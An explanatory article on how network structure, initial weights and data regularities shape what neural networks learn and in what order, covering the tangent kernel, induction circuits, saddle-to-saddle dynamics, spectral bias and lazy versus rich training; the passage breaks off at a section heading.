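# The causal influence of structure on how neural networks learn

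## What happens in a training step, and what does it mean for structure to cause learning?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or codes for the words of a sentence, and transforms them into other numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs suit some purpose. For a network of any substantial size, an enormous number of weight settings would fit the same training data, and some of them behave quite differently from others on inputs outside that data. The setting that training reaches depends on how the engineers laid out the network, where its weights started, what regularities the data contain, and what the network has already learned. "Structure" is a loose word for all of these. To tell whether structure causes a network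 to learn one thing and not another, we first need to know what happens in a single training step.

### The parts of a training run

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) divides a deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The architecture is the network's fixed plan, which specifies how many layers it has, which numbers feed into which, and what operation each layer performs. The function f(x; θ) gives the network's output on input x when its weights have the values θ. The dataset is a collection of inputs, usually with a target output for each. The task takes the form of a loss, L(θ), a single number that grows as the outputs move away from the targets. In a language model, for instance, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

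The learning rule is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope, which is the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Real runs usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and most add refinements to this rule. A seed, the integer that initializes the random number generator, determines the random starting weights and usually also the order in which the examples arrive.

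Training can be pictured as walking downhill on a loss landscape, where each point is a possible setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the loss. The real landscape is much harder to visualise, because it has as many dimensions as the network has weights, which can mean billions. If the step size shrinks towards zero and the number of steps grows correspondingly, the path becomes a smooth curve that obeys the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Theorists like this idealised version, called gradient flow, because they can often solve it exactly in simple networks. It leaves out the effects of finite step size, such as overshooting the bottom of a narrow valley.

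As Simon and colleagues point out, an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. The subject is still hard because the parts interact in a system with a huge number of variables.

### What forms inside a network

Each layer between the input and the output produces a list of numbers. A representation is the pattern in these numbers that encodes an input. A feature is a property of the input that one can read off the representation, such as whether a passage is in French.

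Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Most are transformers, in which every position in the text has its own list of numbers and each layer adds to the numbers in that list. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with a key at every position up to that point, and copies information from the positions where the match is strong. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. A circuit is a group of these components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

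The best-known example is the induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns using two attention heads in different layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined it on the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where the name "Dursleys" appears several times and ends in the tokens "urs" and "leys". In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information forward, so the position holding "leys" also encodes that "urs" came before it. When "urs" appears again, an induction head in a later layer matches it to that information, attends to the old "leys", and raises the probability of "leys" as the next token. The circuit can also make predictions worse. After it formed, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had already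 followed "Mrs" twice in the passage.

The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it is easy to test for with random ones. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, feed a model 128 random tokens, repeat them once, and measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines induction as a mechanism that ordinary attention heads learn in ordinary training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the pair of heads as sufficient for the behaviour in a small two-layer model. In larger models, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second type of induction head that copies whole words or concepts and works in parallel with the token-by-token kind. When they disabled the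 token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

### How a step on one example changes the output on another

Gradient descent changes weights, and each weight can affect the network's output on many inputs. A step that corrects the network on one input therefore tends to change its outputs on others. A few lines of algebra give the size of that change.

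Take a network with a single output and one training example, input x with target y. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)². By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the error times the gradient of the output, so one step moves the weights by

Δθ = −η (f(x) − y) ∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output on x responds to each weight. Now consider some other input x′. If the step is small, the output there changes by its own list of slopes times the movement of the weights:

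Δf(x′) ≈ ∇f(x′) · Δθ = −η (f(x) − y) ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The last factor is the tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the outputs on x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same direction, K is large and positive, and correcting the network on x moves its output on x′ in the same direction. If the two lists have no overlap, K is zero and the output on x′ does not change, at least to this order of approximation. If K is negative, the outputs move in opposite directions. For a classifier, which turns its raw outputs into probabilities, *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives a similar expression in three parts. One part is the kernel. Another is larger early in training, when the probabilities are still spread out, than later, when they have become peaked.

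The kernel depends on the current weights, so in general it changes during training, though very wide networks can be an exception. The next step can be computed from the weights, the data and the learning rule, but not from the function alone (the output on every possible input), because the function does not determine the kernel. The lecture notes *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) make this point by describing the equation for the weights as complete and the one for the outputs as incomplete.

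### Two networks with the same function

For example, suppose a network with two weights, a and b, computes f(x) = abx. It trains on a single example with input 1 and target 1, using the loss ½(ab − 1)² and a step size of 0.1. Only the product ab affects the output, so the starting weights (0.1, 0.1) and (2, 0.005) give the same function, f(x) = 0.01x, with the same loss and the same error of −0.99.

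The slope of the loss with respect to a is (ab − 1)b, and with respect to b it is (ab − 1)a, so each weight moves in proportion to the other. From the even start, both weights go from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.1099, and the product rises only to about 0.012. From the lopsided start, a barely changes, but b goes from 0.005 to 0.203 because a is large, and the product rises to about 0.41.

| | Even start (0.1, 0.1) | Lopsided start (2, 0.005) |
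|---|---|---|
| Product ab before training | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Tangent kernel K(1, 1) before training | 0.02 | 4.00 |
| Product after one step | 0.012 | 0.41 |
| Steps until the product passes 0.5 | 24 | 2 |
| Final weights under gradient flow | (1, 1) | (2.06, 0.49) |
| Tangent kernel K(1, 1) at the end | 2.00 | 4.47 |

The kernel here is K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′. It differs between the two starts by a factor of 200, which accounts almost exactly for the gap after one step.

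The bottom rows of the table follow from a conserved quantity. Under gradient flow, a² and b² grow at the same rate, so a² − b² never changes. It is 0 for the even start and very nearly 4 for the lopsided one. Both runs end with ab = 1 and compute f(x) = x without error, so their outputs are identical, but their different starts leave them at different points on the curve of solutions. If both networks are then given a new target, the lopsided one will at first respond more than twice as fast.

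*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves a larger, related model in which a list of weights replaces b. In that model too, networks that start with the same product can follow different paths, and the conserved difference between the layers constrains which path each network takes.

In a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged, you can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's function. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) used this kind of rescaling to choose better starting weights. They rescaled each network once, before training, and changed nothing else. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fully connected networks reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5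 times fewer epochs (passes through the data). A convolutional network, a type suited to images, also reached 80% accuracy on test images, compared with 77% for the unscaled version. The benefit was largest at small step sizes and faded as the step size grew.

Imbalance can also hurt learning. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that gradient descent tends to do badly when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights differ greatly in size. One way this can happen is overshooting. If the two-weight network starts at (10, 0.001), it computes the same function as before, but a single step of the same size moves the product from 0.01 to about 9.9, far past the target.

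### Why the question arises

In the two-weight example, both runs arrive at the same function because only one function fits the data. Real data allow more than one. For example, a network could turn "The cat has eaten" into "Has the cat eaten?" by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. These rules give different answers only when the first auxiliary belongs to another clause, as in "The cat that can swim has eaten." A network trained only on simple sentences therefore gets the same loss with either rule.

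McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar kinds of sentence. But their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs with subject and object swapped, where the model had to recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found a related pattern in grammar tasks. Training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences agreed across seeds, but on new kinds of sentence some runs settled on a rule while others kept switching between rules as training continued.

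Later work has found the same kind of spread in models other than BERT. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned to handle longer sums. They saw a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model. They made 80 copies, randomised the last attention layer and output layer of each, and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies stayed near zero accuracy because they had not learned even the answer format, while the rest reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or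 better.

The difference can also stay hidden until later training. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pretrained 278 models that differed only in their seeds, then fine-tuned each one (trained it further on a narrower task). Among models whose final pretraining loss fell within a 5% band, generalisation after fine-tuning varied 7.2-fold. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only 2 were among the 15 that later generalised well. When seven of the pretrained models were fine-tuned fourteen times each with fresh seeds, most kept their rank. Something in the pretrained weights evidently affected later learning but hardly showed in the loss. Varying the seed isn't enough to identify it, because the seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data.

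### What counts as structure

The architecture is structure that stays fixed throughout a run. The starting weights are the values the run begins with, and they were the only thing that varied in the two-weight example. Structure in the data means its regularities, such as how often phrases repeat, which words occur together, and whether two rules agree on every training example.

The architecture, data and loss function together determine the loss landscape, so an experimenter can change it only by changing at least one of them. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) treats the landscape as a link in a chain, in which patterns in the data shape the landscape's geometry, the geometry shapes the course of training, and training shapes the model's internal structure.

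The circuits and representations that a network has already learned partway through a run are also structure. They are products of everything above, but they may also influence the rest of training. Fittschen and colleagues showed that learned structure and starting weights have different effects. They trained a transformer three times from the same random starting weights in its main body, changing the order of the data, the division of text into tokens and the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token). The three runs had no induction heads in common. When the body came instead from a model that had already formed an induction circuit on English text, the induction heads appeared in nearly the same places every time.

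### Limiting, predicting and changing

"Structure shapes learning" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

Saying that structure causes learning can mean that structure limits what a network is able to learn. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot do the task unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can. Intuitively, this is because the position that holds the answer has no information about what came before it until some layer puts it there. Such a limit does not determine which of the remaining possibilities training will lead to. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, one-layer models never learned the longer sums, however wide they were. Successes appeared abruptly once a model was large enough, but most seeds still failed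 at sizes somewhat above that threshold.

Another meaning is that structure predicts what a network will learn. Olsson and colleagues found that in transformers with more than one layer, induction heads form in a narrow window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In that window the models also abruptly get better at in-context learning, which is using earlier text to predict later text. The heads are therefore a good sign of the ability, but they may not cause it. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that models learn at this point how to combine information across layers in general, and that this produces both the heads and the ability.

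The strongest claim is that changing the structure changes what the network learns. Olsson and colleagues provided some evidence for this by altering the architecture. They let each head blend the current token's key with the previous token's key in a learned proportion, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise barely do, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This shows that the architecture affected learning. It also supports the idea that induction heads were responsible, though the same change might have helped in other ways. In small models, they also disabled induction heads after training, and most of the in-context learning disappeared. This is good evidence of how the heads contribute to the model's current predictions, but testing whether they affect what the model learns next requires further training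 after the change.

### The interventionist test

The interventionist theory of causation, from philosophy, suits such experiments. On this theory, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is an outside change to X that affects Y only through X and is unrelated to Y's other causes. A barometer's reading predicts storms but doesn't cause them, because moving the needle doesn't change the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses two versions of the idea, Judea Pearl's and James Woodward's.

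To test whether a structure affects what a neural network learns, an experimenter copies a training run at some moment and changes the structure in the copy, keeping the data, their order, the step size and the loss the same. The experimenter then trains both networks further and compares what they learn. Because two runs can diverge by chance, the experimenter repeats the comparison over several seeds and adds a control that changes some other part of the network by a similar amount. The two-weight example passes this test especially clearly, because even the function is the same before the step. Changing a circuit requires replacing many weights at once, so it is debatable whether the circuit or the individual weights are the cause.

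Fittschen and colleagues ran this kind of test on the induction circuit. They first trained a donor model with 127 million weights on English text. They then reset its embeddings and output layer, so that only the body of the network kept anything from that stage, and trained it on different English text. The donor learned faster than a model with random weights. Its lead was greatest while it alone had induction heads, and shrank by more than half as the random model formed its own. So far, this evidence was only a correlation, and the first stage of training may simply have left the weights in a state that is easier to train from.

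To transplant the circuit, they copied the two previous-token heads, the four induction heads and the whole first layer into an otherwise random model. This recovered 79% of the donor's gain, measured after 30 million words, while copying the first layer with six randomly chosen heads recovered 37%. Replacing only the circuit's weights in the donor with random ones left 6% of the gain. However, the whole first layer is a lot to copy along with six heads, and the transplanted weights might have carried some knowledge of English. To address the second problem, the researchers wrote an induction circuit by hand into a random model, using statistics measured on the donor but none of its weights. The result matched the full donor.

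Donors trained on English lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as much as 45% after 10 million words of the second stage. After 300 million words the reduction was about 1%, within the variation between seeds. The intervention therefore mainly changed how soon the network learned, with little sign of a lasting difference on this one measure.

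## Why are some parts of a task learned before others?

For some simple networks, theorists can calculate in advance which part of a task the network will learn first and how long it will take to learn the next.

### A network simple enough to solve

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear operation, such as ReLU, between them. With two layers it computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. The product of two matrices is another matrix, so a single layer could compute the same functions, but it would learn them differently. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the gradient flow equations for the deeper network in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

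Suppose the network has to learn the properties of a canary, a penguin and an owl. The input is three numbers, with a 1 for the current bird and a 0 for the others. The output is eight properties. Five are true of all three birds (feathers, beak, wings, two legs, laying eggs). Of the other three, being yellow is true only of the canary, swimming only of the penguin, and hunting at night only of the owl.

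What drives learning here is the input–output correlation matrix, Σ, which records how strongly each output goes with each input. In this example it is simply the table of which bird has which property. A standard tool, the singular value decomposition, splits any such matrix into modes:

Σ = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each mode pairs an input pattern, q, with an output pattern, p, and its strength, s, measures how strongly the two go together. The patterns of different modes are at right angles to each other. The bird table has one mode of strength 4 for what the birds have in common and two modes of strength 1 for how they differ.

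If the network's weights line up with these patterns, each mode needs only two numbers. One, a, is how strongly the first layer passes the input pattern to the hidden layer, and the other, b, is how strongly the second layer passes it on to the output pattern. The mode's strength in the network is u = ab, and it should end up at s. This is the two-weight network again, with s as the target:

da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab)

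By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start out equal they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2ab = 2u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor a² + b² is the tangent kernel from the two-weight example. While u is tiny the kernel is tiny too, and the mode barely learns. As u grows, learning speeds up, until the remaining error s − u runs out. The result is an S-shaped curve, which reaches half its final height at

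t = (1/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting strength. One unit of time is the training time constant, 1/η, or 100 steps at a step size of 0.01.

When each mode starts at u₀ = 0.001, the mode of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04 and the modes of strength 1 at time 3.45. At time 2, the strong mode is more than 99.9% complete and the weak ones are at about 5%. The network then assigns every bird the five shared properties at nearly full strength and each of the distinctive properties at about a third, including swimming for the canary. *Neural networks* (2023) points out that deep linear networks reproduce, at least qualitatively, several patterns in how children learn concepts, including learning broad distinctions before fine ones.

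The order comes from the layers. For D layers of weights that start out equal, the equation becomes

du/dt = D u^(2 − 2/D) (s − u)

With one layer this is du/dt = s − u, and every mode reaches half its final strength at time 0.69, regardless of what that strength is. So a one-layer network would learn that the canary is yellow as quickly as it learned that the canary has feathers. The two architectures can compute the same functions and have the same data, so this clearly shows that architecture can affect learning without limiting what a network can learn.

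The order can also determine where training ends. Saxe and colleagues note that if the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are modes, the only stable solution keeps the strongest modes and drops the rest. With a single hidden neuron, the bird network would stop at the one-third swimmer.

### What the solution assumes

The calculation requires whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. The bird example meets this requirement because each bird has its own input. With correlated inputs, progress on one mode can change the error on another, so the equation no longer describes each mode separately.

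The starting weights must also be small and aligned with the modes. Random weights are not aligned, so the modes interfere with each other, which delays learning. Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters by training networks on 32 inputs with 1,000 properties each, generated from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely. So did a network with tanh neurons, whose response flattens out for large inputs, though the researchers warned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

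A small starting strength spreads out the times at which the network learns the modes. If the starting strength is a thousand times lower, the network learns the strong bird mode 0.86 time units later but the weak ones 3.45 units later, so the gap between them roughly doubles. Large random starting weights tend to make the order less distinct. Simon and colleagues list other factors that strengthen the tendency to learn a few modes first, including more layers, noisier gradients from small batches, and a penalty on large weights.

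### Why the loss falls in steps

In the bird example, the loss (half the total squared error) starts at about 9, drops to about 1 when the network has learned the common mode, flattens out, and then drops to 0.

The flat stretches come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, like the ground at a mountain pass. One saddle point is where all the weights are zero. The gradient is zero there because a and b each move in proportion to the other, but the loss falls if they grow together. A network with small weights starts near this point and takes a long time to leave. After it learns the common mode, the other modes are still near zero, so it is close to another saddle and slows down again. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

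*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the account beyond linear networks. It treats a layer as a collection of units, which can be neurons, attention heads or convolutional kernels (small filters that a network slides across an image). A solution counts as simple if a network with few units could express it. For a ReLU network, a simple solution is a function with few kinks.

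Their argument begins with a narrow network that has done as well as it can. Adding a unit whose weights are all zero leaves the function unchanged and every weight's gradient at zero, so the narrow network's solution is also a stationary point of the wider network, usually a saddle. There are also paths between these saddles along which a wide network behaves like a narrow one. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the network keeps acting as if it had one unit fewer.

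Training follows these paths only if a few units or directions grow well ahead of the rest. In linear networks, the data causes this, because strong modes grow faster than weak ones across all the neurons at once. In networks whose units depend on the square of their weights, the starting weights cause it. A simple model of such a unit is dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still below 0.04, so a 25% lead has grown to a 26-fold one. Linear self-attention, which is attention without its usual nonlinear step, behaves in much the same way.

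This difference leads to predictions that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations by changing one factor at a time. Adding attention heads should shorten the plateaus, because the largest starting values will lie closer together, whereas adding neurons to a linear network should make little difference. Making all the modes equally strong should remove every plateau after the first in a linear network, but only shorten them in the attention model.

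The results on saddles and paths hold for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, including in deep networks. The explanation of why training follows the paths covers only two-layer networks that are linear or quadratic in each unit's weights. For other networks, the evidence comes from simulations. Tanh networks are an exception. Their neurons line up early in training, but these aligned neurons don't act as a single neuron, so nothing guides the network to the next saddle.

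### Alternating Gradient Flows

The saddles explain why there are steps, but not which neuron will produce the next step or when. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for predicting both in two-layer networks with very small starting weights. It treats each neuron as either active or dormant, where dormant means its weights are too small to affect the output. The residual is the part of the target that the active neurons have not yet fitted.

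1. Start with every neuron dormant, so that the residual is the whole target.
2. Let each dormant neuron turn towards the direction that maximises its utility, which is the average over the data of its output times the residual.
3. Keep a running total of each neuron's utility. The first neuron whose total crosses a threshold becomes active. The threshold is higher for neurons that started smaller.
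4. Let all the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. A neuron can become dormant again during this phase.
5. Compute the new residual and return to step 2. Stop when no dormant neurons remain or the loss has reached a local minimum.

Steps 2 and 3 correspond to a plateau in the loss, and step 4 to a drop. Splitting training into these steps is reasonable because a tiny neuron changes direction much faster than it changes size, so it can find a good direction well before it noticeably affects the loss.

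Kunin and colleagues proved that, for one simple class of networks in which each input has its own pair of weights, the procedure matches gradient flow exactly in the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero. They also applied it to linear networks with correlated inputs. They conjecture that these networks still add one mode at a time and fit the data as well as that number of modes allows, and their simulations closely match this prediction.

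Kunin and colleagues also studied modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Researchers had already examined the internals of networks trained on this task and found that the networks represent numbers as waves. Kunin and colleagues encoded each number as a shifted copy of one pattern, built from three waves with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves from the largest coefficient to the smallest. In the theory, a neuron's maximum utility is proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so halving the coefficient cuts that utility to an eighth and the wave takes much longer to emerge.

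The procedure doesn't yet cover deeper networks. Real loss curves also often look smooth. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small steps, but this is still a hypothesis.

### Pathways that many tasks share

The layout of a network, like the strength of the modes in its data, can make some parts of a task faster to learn. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied networks built from linear pathways, with gates that switch pathways on or off for each input. The gates make the network nonlinear overall, but the mathematics of linear networks still applies within each pathway.

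A network that translates among ten languages could give each of the 100 combinations of input and output language (counting a language paired with itself) its own pathway, or send them all through a shared middle layer. Either solution would fit the training data, but a weight that lies on many pathways receives a contribution to its gradient from each of them. If P combinations share a middle layer, its growth rate is proportional to P, and the growth rate of the layers on either side is proportional to √P. When all 100 combinations share it, the middle layer initially learns 100 times as fast as it would with separate pathways, and the outer layers learn 10 times as fast.

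When a network contains both shared and separate pathways, the shared ones remove most of the error before the separate ones have grown. This affects generalization as well as speed, because only the shared solution works on combinations that were missing from training. In the simulations, shared pathways reliably dominated once training covered about 40% of the combinations. Below that, their early advantage was too small. A similar threshold appeared in experiments with real images, which used up to 10,000 combinations of rotated inputs and reshuffled outputs. With larger starting weights, the networks still learned the trained combinations but failed on new ones.

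The researchers set the gates by hand, so the theory doesn't explain how an ordinary network would develop such pathways. But the theory sometimes describes ordinary networks well. On a small task that no linear network can solve, the gated model's loss curve closely matched that of a ReLU network. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds on this approach to analyse ReLU networks more generally.

### How a concept becomes a direction

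The order of learning also affects a network's internal representations. In many trained networks, a concept corresponds to a direction. For example, the change from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the change from "man" to "woman". *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) solves a model of how such directions form.

Their model has two concepts, such as shape and colour. Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives a shape direction for red things, and blue things have one too. The abstraction score, α, is the cosine of the angle between these directions, so it is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. The score depends on two modes. The shape mode separates squares from circles whatever their colour. The interaction mode separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles.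 If ν is the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the shape mode, then

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

The inputs and the targets each have their own ratio, ν_x and ν_y. In a two-layer linear network whose output layer is always at its best setting, the representation ends up with ν = √(ν_x ν_y). For example, ratios of 1/2 and 1/8 give a final ν of 1/4 and a score of 0.6. If the targets contain no interaction, the final score is 1.

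The score can overshoot before reaching its final value. When ν_x ν_y is less than 1, the shape mode grows first, and the directions become more nearly parallel than they will be at the end. The score then falls as the interaction mode catches up. The smaller the starting weights, the higher the peak and the longer it lasts. A network could therefore seem to have a perfectly consistent shape direction when training stops, even though more training would have made it less consistent.

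Yang and colleagues found that larger starting weights gave a lower peak in small convolutional networks, as predicted. They also extended the theory to very wide nonlinear networks, in which ReLU makes the result depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. The extended theory predicts that a nonlinearity generally weakens the parallel structure in whatever passes through it. To test this, they removed the nonlinearity from one block of Gemma 4, an open language model, just before the point of measurement. The directions became more parallel for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, such as the change from an English word to its Spanish equivalent. Simple classifiers for these concepts became about one percentage point more accurate on average. This result supports the claim about nonlinearities, but because the model was already trained, it is little evidence about the order in which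 Gemma learned anything.

### Low frequencies first

Ordinary nonlinear networks also tend to find simple functions before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Its best-measured form is the tendency to fit low frequencies first, which *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) named spectral bias. A curve can be broken down into waves, with low frequencies giving its broad shape and high frequencies its fine detail. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describe an experiment with a target made of ten waves of equal size, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted them from lowest to highest frequency. Changing the sizes of the waves did not change this order.

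The tangent kernel explains part of this. If the kernel stays nearly constant during training, certain patterns of error shrink without changing shape, each decaying as e^(−λt), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and depends on the kernel. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a result of this kind for very wide networks, and showed that smoother patterns are easier to learn when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. The differences in speed can be large. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) shows that, in a simplified one-layer model, the highest frequency resolved grows only as the fourth root of the number of steps, so doubling that frequency takes 16 times as many steps.

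Networks don't always learn low frequencies first. In the modular addition network, the order depended on the size of each wave, not its frequency. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that the underlying tendency is to first learn the main directions of variation in the data as the network receives it. When the input features are constructed around a chosen frequency, the network learns frequencies near that one before low ones. The type of network also matters. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that networks that learn the shape of their nonlinear functions pick up high frequencies more evenly. However, their loss landscape is more sharply curved, which can make training unstable.

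### When learning the simple part first does harm

Spectral bias probably helps networks generalise on natural data, where most of the signal is at low frequencies. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) makes this point, but adds that high-frequency errors can remain after the loss has levelled off.

A more serious problem arises when a simple feature predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined pairs of images. A handwritten 0 always came with a car, and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the pair. The networks used only the digits, so replacing the vehicle didn't change their answers. Neither using larger networks nor averaging several networks fixed this. The 2026 paper reports that networks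 can be found to attend to the vehicles if one treats the top-ranked components as the most important features.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when a misleading feature wins in a small linear model. Let β_c be the strength of the feature that really determines the label, β_s the strength of the misleading one, and α the fraction of examples in which the misleading feature agrees with the label. The misleading feature dominates when

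β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Each side is the correlation between a feature and the label, the same kind of quantity that sets a mode's strength in the bird example. If the features agree in 95% of examples, the misleading one needs to be only about 11% stronger than the real one.

The learning rule can change the order in which a network learns features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent on small batches with Muon, a method that makes each update about equally large in all its main directions. The task was to recognise digits in images that also contained a misleading pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because it learned the digit first. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent learned the pixel first, and Muon did better because it learned both at the same time.

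Researchers disagree about where simplicity bias comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the view that it comes from how weights specify a function, since even untrained networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. That may well explain part of the bias, but the learning rule must matter too, because the same architecture trained on the same data can learn features in a different order with Muon than with gradient descent.

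The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data it fails to explain. A complex rule shortens the total only if there are enough examples for it to explain. More data can therefore move a network from a simple shortcut to a better, more complex feature, but it can also lead the network to learn complex cues that are unreliable outside the training data. In the paper's experiments, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts.

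*Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) found that an image generator trained with a standard loss overproduced low and middle frequencies by about 20% and had too little fine texture even at the end of training. The paper suggests that the early focus on low frequencies permanently impairs the model's ability to produce fine detail. However, the same gap would appear if the model were still learning fine detail, but very slowly. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an experiment that changes only the early phase and then trains for much longer.

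## When does training change a network's internal representations?

In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the hidden value on input 1 is a. From the even start, training moves the hidden value from 0.1 to 1, and the tangent kernel grows 100-fold. From the lopsided start, it moves only from 2 to 2.06, and the kernel grows by 12%. Researchers call training rich when internal representations change substantially and lazy when they barely change.

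### Fitting the data without moving the weights

It may seem odd that a network can learn a task while its weights stay almost where they were. The explanation starts from the fact that any smooth function looks straight from close up. Near the starting weights θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though it can be a complicated function of x. The approximation is accurate as long as the weights stay close enough to θ₀ that the slopes hardly change.

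Suppose we multiply the network's output by a constant, α. In practice, researchers first subtract the output that the network gives at its random starting weights, so that a large α doesn't magnify it. Moving the weights by Δθ changes the output by about α∇f · Δθ, so raising the output on some example by 1 takes a movement proportional to 1/α. The largest term that the linear approximation leaves out is proportional to α times the square of this movement, so it is also proportional to 1/α. As α grows, the weights move less and the linear approximation improves, but the output still rises by 1.

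The two-weight network, with output α(ab − 1)x, starts at a = b = 1 and is trained on input 1 with target 1. Under gradient flow a and b stay equal, so training ends where a² = 1 + 1/α.

| Output multiplier α | Final value of a and b | Growth of the tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 11-fold |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2-fold |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1% |

If the kernel stays fixed, one can add up the effects of all the training steps in advance. For training examples x₁ to xₙ, the result is

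f(x) = f₀(x) + c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

where f₀ is the starting function and cᵢ is the total correction that came from example i. Training with squared error continues until the outputs match the targets, and this requirement determines the c's. Statisticians call this method kernel regression. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, with the kernel as the measure of similarity. Architecture and starting weights then affect learning only through f₀ and K.

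### What a fixed kernel predicts and what it misses

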